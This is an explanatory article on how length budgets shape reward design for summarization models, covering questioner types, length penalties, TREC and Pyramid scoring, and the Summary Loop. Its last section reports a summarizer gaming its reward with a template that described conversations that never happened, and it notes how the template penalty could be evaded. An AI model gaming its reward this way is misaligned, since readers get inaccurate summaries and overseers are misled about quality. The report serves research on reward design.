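# Length and information budgets in questioner-summarizer games

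## The game, the length limit and why copying wins without one

A questioner-summarizer game is a method for training or testing language models that write summaries. One model summarizes a source text, a second party picks questions about the source, and a third tries to answer them using only the summary. The summary's score is the share of questions answered correctly. A program can count correct answers, so the method replaces a loose judgment about whether a summary is good.

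The summarizer is the model that writes the summary. The questioner chooses the questions, and can be a model, a person or a fixed procedure, such as drawing from a prewritten list. The answerer reads the summary and the question but never the source. Papers use other names for these roles, such as "speaker" and "listener", or "condenser" and "interpreter".

In each round, the summarizer receives the source and writes a summary. The questioner then picks a question, the answerer answers it from the summary, and a grader compares that answer with the correct one. The summarizer earns a point if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, though some graders give partial credit. In training, reinforcement learning then makes the summarizer more likely to produce summaries like those that earned high rewards. Because the summarizer writes before it knows the question, it has to cover whatever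 a reader might want to know.

An early form of this reward appears in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), where a system was rewarded for selecting passages that could stand in for a whole document for answering important questions about it. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, built the summarization game, with a small language model as summarizer, a question-answering model as answerer, and questions from existing reading-comprehension datasets. They trained the summarizer but froze the answerer, which kept it from adapting to any odd code the summarizer might invent. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, also froze their scoring models, because models trained together might "coordinate and cheat".

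### The copying argument

These rules don't mention length. Suppose there is no limit, so the summarizer can hand over the whole source unchanged. Everything in a faithful summary comes from the source, so an answerer with the source can answer every question they could answer from the summary. This holds however the questioner chooses questions. Copying is therefore never worse than any other strategy, and it is strictly better than any summary that lacks something the questioner might ask about.

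Without a length limit, a tougher questioner makes the problem of lazy summaries worse. Suppose the questioner looks for the question that the summary handles worst, and finds a gap. The summarizer can add the missing passage without any penalty, since all the earlier answers are still there. The questioner then finds another gap, and the summarizer closes that one too. This continues until the summary holds everything in the source that anyone could ask about, which happens sooner with a better questioner.

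The argument assumes that the answerer reads long text as well as short text. Real models don't quite do this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew. If the assumption fails badly enough, the answerer can do better with a good summary than with the source, but the assumption is a reasonable starting point for short passages. Stöpler and colleagues tested something close to this assumption before any training. They deleted random stretches from passages and gave the rest to their answerer, and its performance fell gradually as the deletions grew on all 17 datasets.

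Summary evaluations can have the same problem. In *QAPyramid* (2024), Zhang, Wan and colleagues score a summary by the share of a fixed set of question-answer pairs that it covers. They point out that this measures only recall, with no deduction for anything else in the summary, so a copy of the source document would get a perfect score. To correct for this, they mark down summaries that are longer than a human-written reference. Human raters also tend to favor length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the trained models wrote longer summaries than the reference ones because raters preferred longer summaries.

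Stöpler and colleagues ran one condition of the summarization game with no penalty for length. The summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it, and their wording moved closer to the passage's. No model in the main experiments ended up copying the passage outright, although one in a preliminary experiment did. The summarizer had only 60 million parameters and trained for 240 steps, so it is hard to say whether, with longer training, the summaries would have stayed at around 70% or become full copies.

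*Thinking as Compression* (2026) provides a harder test of the argument because its summarizer sees the question before writing, and so has much less reason to include material irrelevant to it. With a target of one eighth of the source and the full reward in place, the shortened texts averaged 9.9% of the source's length, and the answerer was exactly right 51.8% of the time. Removing the part of the reward that enforced the budget raised the length to 36.2% and the exact answers to 58.3%. Both experiments show that ordinary ready-made questions are enough to make summaries longer, but neither had an adversarial questioner, so they don't show what happens when one searches for gaps.

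### Five facts and three questioners

A small example shows what a limit changes. A water company sends out a notice of 100 tokens, tokens being the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. The notice holds five facts, each 20 tokens long. Households ask about them at different rates:

- when the water goes off: 40% of questions
- which streets lose supply: 25%
- where to collect bottled water: 20%
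- the helpline number and its hours: 10%
- which contractor is doing the work: 5%

Each question concerns one fact, part of a fact is useless, and stating any fact takes at least 20 tokens. The summarizer has a budget, or limit on the summary's size, of 40 tokens, so it can keep only two facts. How well it can do depends on the questioner.

A stochastic questioner draws each question at random from the odds above. The best summary against this questioner keeps the shut-off time and the streets, which covers 40 + 25 = 65% of questions.

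An oblivious questioner knows how the summarizer works but picks the hardest question without seeing the summary. If the summarizer always keeps the time and the streets, the questioner always asks about the contractor and the score is zero. The summarizer can instead pick two of the five facts at random, with every fact equally likely. Any fact the questioner asks about then has a two in five chance of being in the summary, for a score of 40%. No other method does better, because the summary holds only two facts, so the five facts' chances of being included add up to at most two and the smallest is at most two fifths.

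An adaptive questioner reads the summary before picking a question. If the summary leaves out three facts, the questioner asks about one of them and the summarizer scores zero. Choosing at random which facts to include doesn't help the summarizer, because the questioner sees which ones were left out before asking.

The same calculation for other budgets gives the best score the summarizer can secure in each case:

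| Budget (tokens) | Facts that fit | Stochastic questioner | Oblivious questioner | Adaptive questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 40 | 2 | 65% | 40% | 0% |
| 60 | 3 | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| 80 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| 100 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the budget reaches the length of the source, so the summarizer copies it and every questioner loses. In the rows above, the value of each extra fact depends on the questioner. Against the stochastic questioner, each extra fact adds fewer points than the one before (40, then 25, 20, 10 and 5), so a short summary already captures most of the value. Against the oblivious questioner, every extra fact adds 20 points. Against the adaptive questioner, a summary is worth nothing until it is complete.

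In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) distinguish these kinds of questioner in a formal game about AI agents that must shrink their working history. They prove results for stochastic and oblivious questioners and leave the adaptive case open. They also indicate when each model fits. For example, users tend to ask about recent instructions, so a summarizer that knows this can prioritize them. When someone is probing an agent for things it has forgotten, the summarizer has to hedge across possible questions.

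In the example, hedging by choosing two facts at random secures 40% against an oblivious questioner, but it also gets only 40% with ordinary households, where a summary giving the time and the streets would get 65%. A team that trains against hostile questions and then deploys to ordinary users therefore gives up 25 points for protection it may not need. The reverse mistake loses 40 points, because the summary that serves households best scores zero against an oblivious questioner.

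### Culpable omissions

With a length budget, missing content no longer means a bad summary. At 40 tokens, the best summary for households leaves out the bottled-water points, so a fifth of all questions go unanswered. To include them, the summarizer would have to drop either the shut-off time or the streets, and both matter more.

If the summarizer keeps the time and the helpline, the summary is the same length but answers 50% of questions, 15 points below the best possible score for 40 tokens. The missing streets are a culpable omission, meaning content that a better summary of the same size would have included.

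Whether an omission is a mistake therefore depends on the length limit. At 60 tokens there is room for the bottled water, and a summarizer that includes the helpline as its third item instead scores 75% when it could have scored 85%. At 100 tokens, or with no limit, leaving out even the contractor's name is a mistake, because the summarizer could have copied the whole source and scored higher. A questioner who penalizes every omission without considering the summary's length is in effect applying the no-limit standard, and a summarizer trained against that questioner does best by copying the source.

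*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used a similar idea in its instructions for human raters. Raters had to check that a summary left out nothing more important than what it contained. When two summaries differed in length, say 100 tokens and 200, raters treated each summary's length as its budget and judged which summary had used its budget better. The project still capped summaries of the book's own text at 128 tokens and set higher limits for summaries of summaries. Under these instructions, length had an insignificant effect on the ratings.

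The word "better" in the definition also covers better wording. The example assumes that each fact needs at least 20 tokens. A summarizer that padded the shut-off time to 40 tokens would be culpable for leaving out the streets, even though it had run out of room.

The choice is harder when facts differ in length. Suppose the shut-off time is a timetable that takes 40 tokens however it is worded. A 40-token summary can hold either the timetable, worth 40%, or the streets and the bottled water together, worth 45%. The summarizer should therefore leave out the most popular fact, but it would wrongly include it if it took the highest-value facts first. This is an example of the knapsack problem, in which one must pack the most value into a bag of limited size. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization by Human Memory Simulation* (2021) uses the same problem to choose sentences under a token budget.

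Whether an omission counts as a fault also depends on the kind of questioner. Against an oblivious questioner, a single summary cannot be at fault, since a good random method might have drawn any pair of facts. A method is at fault if it never includes some fact. Against an adaptive questioner, every summary scores zero below 100 tokens, so no omission is a fault because no other summary of the same size would do better. A training procedure that compares rewards would learn nothing from such a game, because the summary with the time and the streets would get the same reward as the summary with the helpline and the contractor.

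One fix is to weight the question that the adaptive questioner finds by how often people ask it. A summary that gives the time and the streets then loses 20 points, for omitting the bottled water, while one that gives the time and the helpline loses 25, for omitting the streets. This restores the ranking and the distinction between omissions that a summarizer should be held responsible for and omissions that the budget forced on it.

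### Limits, ratios and prices

Different ways of imposing a budget can lead to different summaries of the same source. The simplest is a fixed limit in words or tokens. Another is a compression ratio, the summary's length divided by the source's length, so 40 tokens out of 100 is a ratio of 0.4. Papers often report the inverse, so "4x" compression means a ratio of 0.25. For the water notice, 4x compression would allow 25 tokens, enough for one 20-token fact, and 8x would not leave room for any.

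*GACC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models shorten text for a stated purpose, uses a ratio to set the length limit. It multiplies the source's length by the ratio, rounds down, and gives the model the result as a token limit, along with the source and the purpose. Unlike a fixed limit, this limit grows with the source even when the extra length adds no information. Suppose the water company prints its notice twice on the same sheet, so that the source is 200 tokens long but holds the same five facts. A fixed limit of 40 tokens still allows two facts and a score of 65%, while a ratio of 0.4 allows 80 tokens, four facts and a score of 95%. A ratio therefore makes repetitive sources easier to summarize well, while a fixed limit makes long sources harder if they are dense throughout.

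A limit also needs a rule for summaries that exceed it. *GACC-Bench* keeps only the first tokens up to the limit, and *Thinking as Compression* likewise cuts the text at the budget before the answerer sees it. The order of the content then matters. A 60-token summary that opened with the helpline and the contractor and ended with the shut-off time would lose the time if cut to 40 tokens, leaving enough information to answer 15% of questions.

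The other approach is to subtract a length penalty from the reward for each unit of length and let the summarizer decide how much to write. Suppose the penalty is 0.75 points per token, so including a 20-token fact reduces the reward by 15 points. The shut-off time adds 40 points, the streets 25 and the bottled water 20, so all three are worth including. The helpline adds 10 and the contractor 5, so the summarizer leaves both out. The net score is 85 − 45 = 40 points, compared with 35 for including only the first two facts, 35 for adding the fourth, and 25 for copying the whole notice.

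The per-token penalty therefore has the same effect as a 60-token limit, without anyone having to specify 60 tokens. Any penalty between 0.5 and 1 point per token gives the same result. Below 0.25 points per token, even including the detail about the contractor gains more points than it loses, so the summarizer copies the text. Above 2 points per token, the best summary is an empty one. Since a penalty can be too low or too high, somebody has to find the range in between.

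*SUMONE* (2026), a system that summarizes for the memory of AI agents, uses a price of this kind. It measures quality by how well another model can rebuild hidden blocks of the source from the summary, and then sets

reward = quality − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length).

λ is the penalty, in points, for a summary of the maximum length. In the water example, the maximum is 100 tokens, so a λ of 75 gives the penalty of 0.75 points per token.

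Stöpler and colleagues considered both a cut-off and a length penalty. They chose the penalty because it changes the reward smoothly, which they expected to make training more stable. Their formula gives relative length a weight of λ and the answer a weight of 1 − λ, and they tried λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. For the water notice, a λ of 0.1 takes off about 0.11 points per token, too little to deter the summarizer from copying. A λ of 0.5 takes off 1 point per token, so mentioning the bottled water adds just enough reward to offset its length. In their experiments, the length penalty began to dominate at a λ of 0.5. At that value and above, the summaries were shorter at the end of training than at the start, and the answers were worse.

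A length penalty is useful only when it is set against a reward for content. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a control experiment in which a summarizer trained for 40 steps on the length penalty alone. The median summary length fell to 139 tokens, and accuracy on the task fell by 11.2 points.

Under a hard limit, the only downside of adding a token is the content it displaces, while a per-token penalty deducts the same amount for every token, whether or not it displaces anything. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) makes this point about models that reason through several problems within one shared allowance, and it also applies to summaries. With a limit of 50 tokens on the water notice, the summarizer has ten tokens left after two facts and can fill them with pleasantries without losing points. With a penalty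 of 0.75 points per token, those pleasantries would lose it 7.5 points.

A per-token penalty also lets the summary's length vary with the source. Suppose one fact in another notice draws 90% of the questions and the other four draw 2.5% each. At 0.75 points per token, the summarizer keeps only the first fact, because each of the others would add 2.5 points and lose 15. A 60-token limit would let it keep three facts. If all five facts instead draw 20% of the questions each, every fact adds 20 points and loses 15, so under the same penalty the summarizer copies the whole notice.

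That last case is a problem for adversarial games, because an oblivious questioner makes all the facts equally valuable. At a penalty of 0.75 points per token, each extra fact earns 20 points and loses 15, so the summarizer again copies everything. Above 1 point per token, every fact loses more than it earns, and the best summary is empty. The adaptive questioner produces the same jump at the same penalty, because only a complete summary scores anything. In this example, then, a flat penalty against a hostile questioner leads the summarizer to include either every fact or none. Under a hard limit, a summarizer facing an oblivious questioner still has to choose how likely it is to include each fact.

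### From tokens to bits

A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, and the size of that vocabulary limits how much information a token can carry. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. OpenEuroLLM, a European research project, publishes a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, tokens. Picking one token takes 17 yes-or-no choices, so each token carries at most 17 bits. In general, B tokens from a vocabulary of size V carry at most B × log₂ V bits. With this tokenizer, the 40-token budget allows at most 680 bits, and the full water notice carries at most 1,700.

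Ordinary prose conveys far less than the maximum of 17 bits per token. A token reaches 17 bits only if every entry in the vocabulary was equally likely to come next, and in English the next word is often easy to guess. A token to which a model gave a probability of one half conveys one bit. This measure is called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. Stöpler and colleagues tested both a penalty on length and a penalty on surprisal, calculated from the answerer's probabilities. With the length penalty, summaries dropped small words like "the" and "of", each of which counts as much toward the length as a rare name. This effect was much weaker with the surprisal penalty.

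The number of tokens in a text also depends on the tokenizer and the language. OpenEuroLLM measured its current tokenizer at 1.23 tokens per English word and 3.30 per Georgian word, so a 40-token summary holds about 33 English words or 12 Georgian words. The project's previous tokenizer, with the same vocabulary size, needed 22.93 tokens per Georgian word, so a 40-token summary would have stopped partway through the second word. *GACC-Bench* avoids part of this problem by counting every model's output with one common tokenizer. A budget in bits avoids more of it, which is one reason theorists prefer bits.

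Information theory calls the two quantities in the table the rate and the distortion. The rate is the size of the summary, and the distortion is the loss from summarizing, usually measured in these games as the share of questions that the answerer can no longer answer. For the water notice and a stochastic questioner, the lowest possible distortion at a rate of 40 tokens, or at most 680 bits, is 35%. A rate-distortion function gives this minimum for every rate.

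## Older scoring rules that weigh omissions against length

Researchers weighed omissions against length well before neural summarization. In the late 1990s, some tested summaries with a "question game" for human readers. Someone wrote questions about the main content of a text, and readers answered them three times: before reading anything, after reading the summary, and after reading the full text. The first round measured what readers could guess from general knowledge. A summary was better if its score came closer to the full text's.

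The designers of the game paired the compression ratio with a "retention ratio", the share of the text's information that the summary keeps. For the water notice, a summary with the shut-off time and the streets has a compression ratio of 0.4 and, if information is measured by household questions, a retention ratio of 0.65. Adding the bottled water raises the ratios to 0.6 and 0.85. A good summary has a low compression ratio and a high retention ratio, but we can't tell from the ratios alone which of these summaries is better. Combining them into a single score requires deciding how much extra length a piece of information is worth.

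### Vital facts and an allowance of 100 characters

The organizers of TREC, a series of evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had to make that decision in 2003. They had begun to test systems on definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" A system searched a large collection of news articles and returned passages about the person or thing. The task resembles summarizing, with the whole collection as the source. A human assessor with a list of facts took the place of the questioner.

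Voorhees described a pilot of the scoring rule in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. An assessor lists facts about the subject, using the systems' answers and a definition that the question's author wrote. The assessor marks a fact as vital if a good definition must include it, and as okay otherwise. Recall is the share of vital facts that an answer contains, so leaving out an okay fact does not lower recall.

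Voorhees pointed out that if recall were the only measure, a system could return the entire document collection and get a perfect score on every question. The usual remedy is to measure precision too, which here means the share of facts in an answer that belong there. That requires counting every fact in the answer, which assessors found unworkable in a trial. Voorhees gave the example of a fragment about an actor who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", in which the number of facts is hard to determine.

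The rule uses length as a rough substitute. Each listed fact in the answer, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the answer stays within its total allowance. For longer answers,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length.

This simplifies to allowance ÷ length, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. The final score combines the two measures:

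F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall).

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. TREC used a β of 5 in 2003, a value that Voorhees called arbitrary. It kept the same rule in 2004 but lowered β to 3, according to Voorhees in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

Suppose the assessor's list has five vital facts and five okay ones. One system returns four vital facts and two okay ones in 900 characters. Its recall is 0.8, its allowance is 600 characters and its precision is 0.67. Another system copies a 20,000-character source that contains all ten facts. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.05.

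| β | 900-character answer | 20,000-character copy | Break-even length for adding the fifth vital fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 5,425 characters |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 2,625 characters |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1,225 characters |

The last column shows how long the 900-character answer could become if it added the missing vital fact without lowering its score. The system can add 4,525 characters with a β of 5, but only 325 with a β of 1. Choosing β therefore means choosing how much extra length to allow for a vital fact, although the amount also depends on what else is in the answer.

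The copy scores lower than the 900-character answer at every β in the table, but that answer is a good one. A terse answer that stays within its allowance but contains only two of the five vital facts scores 0.41 at a β of 5, well below the copy's 0.58. At a β of 1, the terse answer scores 0.57 and the copy 0.10. When recall is weighted heavily, a system that is bad at choosing what to include can therefore score higher by copying.

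The allowance also creates a smaller loophole. Voorhees meant okay facts to bring neither reward nor penalty, but a short one adds more characters to the allowance than it takes up. Adding a 30-character okay fact to the 900-character answer raises its allowance to 700 characters and its precision from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Long answers at TREC 2003

In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel of the research company BBN Technologies showed how well a long answer could score under this rule. After submitting their official entries, they added a simple baseline that took the top 1,000 documents for each question and collected sentences that mentioned the subject, skipping any in which more than 70% of the words had already appeared. It stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters, a limit they set that high because the score favored recall.

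The baseline scored 0.49, higher than every entry except BBN's own three, the best of which scored 0.555. The median entry scored 0.192. Xu and colleagues suggested that either the technology for definition questions was still immature or a β of 5 had let long answers "fool" the score.

Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), a competing team from MIT, found evidence for the second explanation in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*. Their system scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, while answers from BBN's best entry averaged 2,059. When they recalculated the scores with a β of 1, the two systems were almost level, and the MIT system clearly beat the baseline. They argued that no value of β is correct for everyone, since a student writing a term paper wants full coverage and someone reading on a handheld device wants a short answer.

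BBN's team also had little reason to shorten its answers. Xu and colleagues calculated that perfect precision would have raised their best score from 0.555 to only 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

Still, the pilot gave some support for favoring recall. Before anyone listed facts, assessors had rated the answers of eight systems by overall impression. Their two favorite systems gave answers averaging 936 and 1,121 characters, and their two least favorite gave the shortest answers, averaging 85 and 34 characters. Scores with a β of 5 matched those preferences. At lower values of β, a system averaging 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, and one averaging 1,237 fell from sixth to last, below the two that assessors had liked least. No system averaged much more than 1,200 characters, so these ratings can't show whether people would have liked answers of 4,000.

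### Disagreements about vital facts

The scores also depend on the assessor's list. Hildebrandt and colleagues found the line between vital and okay facts somewhat arbitrary. For the eye care company Bausch & Lomb, the assessor marked the number of employees and the number of countries as vital, but not the location of the headquarters. The researchers thought the headquarters mattered more than the number of countries. They also objected that an answer with every okay fact and no vital ones would score zero, although a reader might find it useful.

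The length allowance also depends on how an assessor divides up facts. "English poet" was a single item on the list for Alexander Pope, so it added 100 characters to the allowance even though it states two facts. The list for El Shaddai had separate items for "catholic charismatic group", "christian organization", "catholic sect" and "religious group", so one short phrase could match all four and add 400 characters.

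Assessors scored inconsistently even when they worked from a list. The MIT team submitted the same definition answers three times and received 0.309 once and 0.282 twice. On the question about Alger Hiss, one copy scored 0.671 and the other two scored zero.

These problems affect individual scores more than rankings. In the pilot, two assessors independently judged every answer, and the resulting rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. However, with 50 questions, the scores of two entries at TREC 2003 had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and Voorhees reported that relatively few pairs did.

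The TREC rule counts a missing vital fact against an answer even if there was no room for it. Whether an omission is culpable, however, depends on what else could have fitted in the same space. Another rule from the same period came closer to judging omissions this way.

### The Pyramid method

Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, proposed the Pyramid method, which uses several people's summaries of the same source to determine which facts matter. Annotators identify the facts in the summaries, and each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, illustrate this with six summaries of news about an industrial espionage case. All six mention that an executive left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that fact has a weight of 6. Three give the date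 as March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. The method is named for the shape of the results, with a few facts that everyone includes at the top and many that only one person includes at the base.

To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its facts and divide by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. Suppose four people summarize the water notice. All four include the shut-off time and the streets, three include the bottled water, two include the helpline and one includes the contractor, so the weights are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A summary with the time and the helpline has a total of 6. The highest possible total for two facts is 8, from the time and the streets, so the summary scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

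This comes close to measuring culpable omission, since the summary loses points for leaving out the streets but not for leaving out the bottled water, which the best pair also leaves out.

However, the method measures size in facts, not words. A summary that uses 40 tokens to state only the shut-off time gets a perfect score, because no other fact has a higher weight. Copying the notice also gets a perfect score, because the best possible summary with five facts contains all five.

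Nenkova and colleagues therefore describe a modified score that compares every summary with the best possible summary containing the average number of facts in the human summaries. The four people in the example included 14 facts in total, an average of 3.5 each. The best total for 3.5 facts is 4 + 4 + 3 + half of 2, or 12.

| Summary | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
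| Streets only | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Time, helpline | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Time, streets | 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Time, streets, bottled water | 11 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Whole notice | 14 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

The modified score no longer gives full marks to a summary with one fact, but it gives more than full marks to the copy of the source. Nenkova and colleagues say that scores above 1 are possible in theory but never occur in practice, even for new summaries by people. But people don't copy the source when they write summaries, and training a system on this score without a length limit would reward it for copying.

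In 2005 the Document Understanding Conference, an annual evaluation of summarizers, set such a limit from outside by asking for summaries of 250 words. Annotators scored 27 summarizers on 20 sets of documents. The modified score correlated better than the original with two assessors' ratings of how well the summaries met the request (0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.86). It was also less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, partly because annotators didn't have to count facts that no human summary contained.

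Weights based on several people's choices avoid relying on one assessor's view of what is vital, but they take a lot of work. With one human summary as the standard, the same new summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the standard. Nenkova and colleagues compared pairs of summaries, using pyramids built from nine human summaries as the reference. They estimated that using one human summary gave a 35% chance of misjudging which summary in a pair was better or whether the two were equally good. Using five reduced the chance to 10%, and they judged four or five to be a reasonable compromise between effort and stability.

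### Comparing summaries of different lengths

Even a good measure of content can mislead when summarizers write at different lengths. On the water notice, the 60-token summary with the helpline as its third fact scores 75%, below the 85% possible at that length, but it still beats the best 40-token summary, which scores 65%.

Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, in *Evaluating sentence compression*, found this problem in research on shortening single sentences. The compression ratio strongly predicted measured quality, and apparent improvements over earlier models were often a side effect of longer output.

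Comparing systems only at equal lengths avoids the problem, but many summarizers choose their own length. For these cases, *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length* (2019) proposes normalizing automatic scores and argues that normalizing would make human ratings more meaningful too. In the water example, one way to normalize is to divide each score by the best possible score at the same length. The 40-token summary then gets 65 ÷ 65 = 100% and the 60-token summary gets 75 ÷ 85 = 88%, which reverses their order. The calculation is easy here because there are only five facts with known odds, but nobody knows the best possible score at each length for a real document. A pyramid can only estimate it from what a handful of people chose to write.

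## The Summary Loop, trained at three word limits

The Pyramid method needs several human summaries of every source, so it can't supply rewards for a training run that covers thousands of articles. The Summary Loop, which Laban and colleagues presented in 2020, needs no human summaries. It blanks out important words in a news article and scores a summary by how well another model can use it to fill in the blanks. The researchers trained separate summarizers with limits of 10, 24 and 45 words (the paper sometimes gives the last as 46) to match the lengths of typical headlines and of the summaries in two news datasets.

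According to *SelfReflect* (2025), the idea goes back to the cloze test, a 1953 exercise for language learners. Earlier in 2020, *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon) used a test of this kind to grade finished summaries. Its scores tracked human ratings about as well as ROUGE did, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The Summary Loop used a similar test as a training reward.

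### How the loop works

The summarizer starts as a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It reads the article and writes until it produces an end marker or reaches its word limit.

A fixed procedure then blanks out every occurrence of the 15 words in the article with the highest tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores. A word scores high if it appears often in this article but in few of the 5,000 news articles used for comparison. The researchers also tried blanking out 10, 12 and 20 words, which made little difference to the summarizers.

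The coverage model fills the blanks. It is a version of BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, and it sees both the summary and the article with its blanks. The rest of the article gives a lot away: with no summary at all, the model still filled 33% of the blanks correctly. The researchers subtract those guesses:

coverage = share of blanks filled with the summary − share filled without it.

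They trained the coverage model beforehand, using the first 50 words of each article in place of a summary, and then froze it.

Coverage alone gives the summarizer no reason to write sentences instead of a list of keywords, so a second frozen model scores fluency:

fluency = 1 − (s − s_low) ÷ (s_high − s_low).

Here s is the summary's average surprisal per token under a language model tuned on news. A summary gets full marks at s_low and none at s_high. This score penalizes some kinds of brevity. The clipped headline "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" got 0.16, while "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" got 0.75.

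The total is

score = 5 × coverage + 1 × fluency,

with 2 points off for certain faults. For each article, the summarizer writes one summary by always taking the likeliest next word and another by sampling. If the sampled summary scores higher, training makes its words more likely, and if it scores lower, less likely.

Both summaries come from the same article, so the share of blanks filled without a summary is the same for both and cancels out when the procedure compares their scores. Subtracting it makes the published coverage figures easier to interpret but does not affect what the summarizer learns.

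### One article at three limits

Laban and colleagues illustrate the limits with an article about Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera. After two weeks of protests, he cancelled two summits Chile was due to host, the APEC economic forum and the COP25 environmental summit.

| Word limit | Words used | Coverage | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.22 | Piñera, the APEC cancellation, Santiago | COP25, the protests, the month |
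| 24 | 20 | 0.33 | Piñera, the APEC cancellation, the month | COP25, the protests, Santiago |
| 45 | 35 | 0.39 | Piñera, the APEC cancellation, Santiago, the day of the announcement, the protests | COP25, the month |

The first seven words score 0.22, the next 13 add 0.11 and the next 15 add 0.06. The returns diminish, as they did for the water notice with a stochastic questioner. Each text comes from a different model, so the longer ones don't simply add to the shorter ones. The 24-word model dropped Santiago, which the 10-word model had kept, and garbled the main point: "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit".

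All three summaries left out COP25, which is half of the news. The shortest reads "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago." Changing it to "Pinera cancelled the APEC and COP25 summits" would have kept it at seven words, so leaving out COP25 was a mistake unless the venue matters more than the second summit. The 45-word model had ten words to spare and could have added COP25 without dropping anything. The summarizer hadn't learned to include COP25, even though naming it should have raised the score, since the masked article has blanks where it stood.

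Across three sets of human-written summaries, length and raw coverage (before the subtraction) had a correlation of 0.56. The coverage model filled 48% of the blanks when given headlines averaging about 10 words, and 73% when given summaries averaging about 46 words. Without a length limit, this reward would favor copying too.

The word limit forced the summarizer to select what to include. The 45-word model reached an average coverage of 0.404 in 47 words, while the first three sentences of the same articles reached 0.421 in 84 words. This comparison favors the model because it was trained on coverage. On ROUGE, which it was not trained on, the first three sentences also scored higher, 40.3 to 37.7.

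Training the 10-word model took ten days. In the first two days, it learned to copy from the article. Copying is a good start under this reward because the copied news prose scores well on fluency and contains some of the blanked words. After that, coverage rose while fluency stayed about level. By the end, its summaries averaged 9.7 of the 10 words allowed.

The 45-word model also copied shorter passages from articles than two earlier systems trained on human summaries. Its copied passages averaged 7.8 words, compared with 14.8 and 25.2 for those systems and 4.2 for the human summaries.

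### Which omissions cost anything

The masking rule serves as the questioner, and each blank is a question. Its choices don't depend on the summary, and all of the blanks count toward the score, so it resembles the stochastic questioner more than the hostile ones. Leaving something out of the summary lowers the score only if the rule blanked it and the coverage model can't predict it from the rest of the article.

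Suppose the water notice repeats the words "bottled" and "helpline" but gives the shut-off time, "9 am", only once. The rule would probably blank the repeated words and leave the time visible. A summary could then omit the time without losing points, although 40% of households ask about it. Each occurrence of a repeated word is also a separate blank, so a word that appears five times counts five times as much as one that appears once.

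Laban and colleagues suggest that for financial documents the rule could blank every number, which would encourage the summarizer to include them. At the same word limit, the numbers would have to displace something else, probably names, and different omissions would lower the score.

A separate problem is that the coverage model can guess some words without the summary's help. If "Chile" is visible and a blank stands near "capital", the model can fill in "Santiago", so the summary earns nothing for mentioning it. That scoring is reasonable for someone who has the article, but readers of a summary usually don't. The coverage model sees most of the source, unlike the answerer in a questioner-summarizer game.

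The visible words can also determine what a sentence means. In the Chile article, "will no longer" stays visible while the words for hosting and summits are blank. A summary saying that Chile would host the summits could therefore help fill the same blanks as a correct summary.

### Templates and inaccurate summaries

During training, the summarizer found several ways to raise its score without summarizing well. The researchers added three penalties of 2 points each:

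- The first applies when any sequence of three words appears twice in a summary.
- The second applies when the summarizer reaches the word limit without producing its end marker, because the text then often stops mid-sentence.
- The third applies when one word takes up the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

The third penalty was added because one model had begun to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". Four of those seven words are filler, but the other three can hold names and keywords, which tf-idf picks out. The template therefore earned a little coverage on many articles, often by reporting conversations that never took place. The penalty would detect the template by the repetition of "talks" as the second word and "about" as the fifth across summaries. A single summary would not be enough evidence, since a sentence in this form is sometimes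 accurate.

A penalty of 2 cancels 0.4 of coverage, slightly more than the total coverage of the longest Chile summary. In the finished models, 2% of summaries repeated a sequence, 5% lacked an end marker and 2.5% matched a template. However, a summarizer could evade the template rule by rotating among three templates with different wording, which could keep every word below the 50% threshold.

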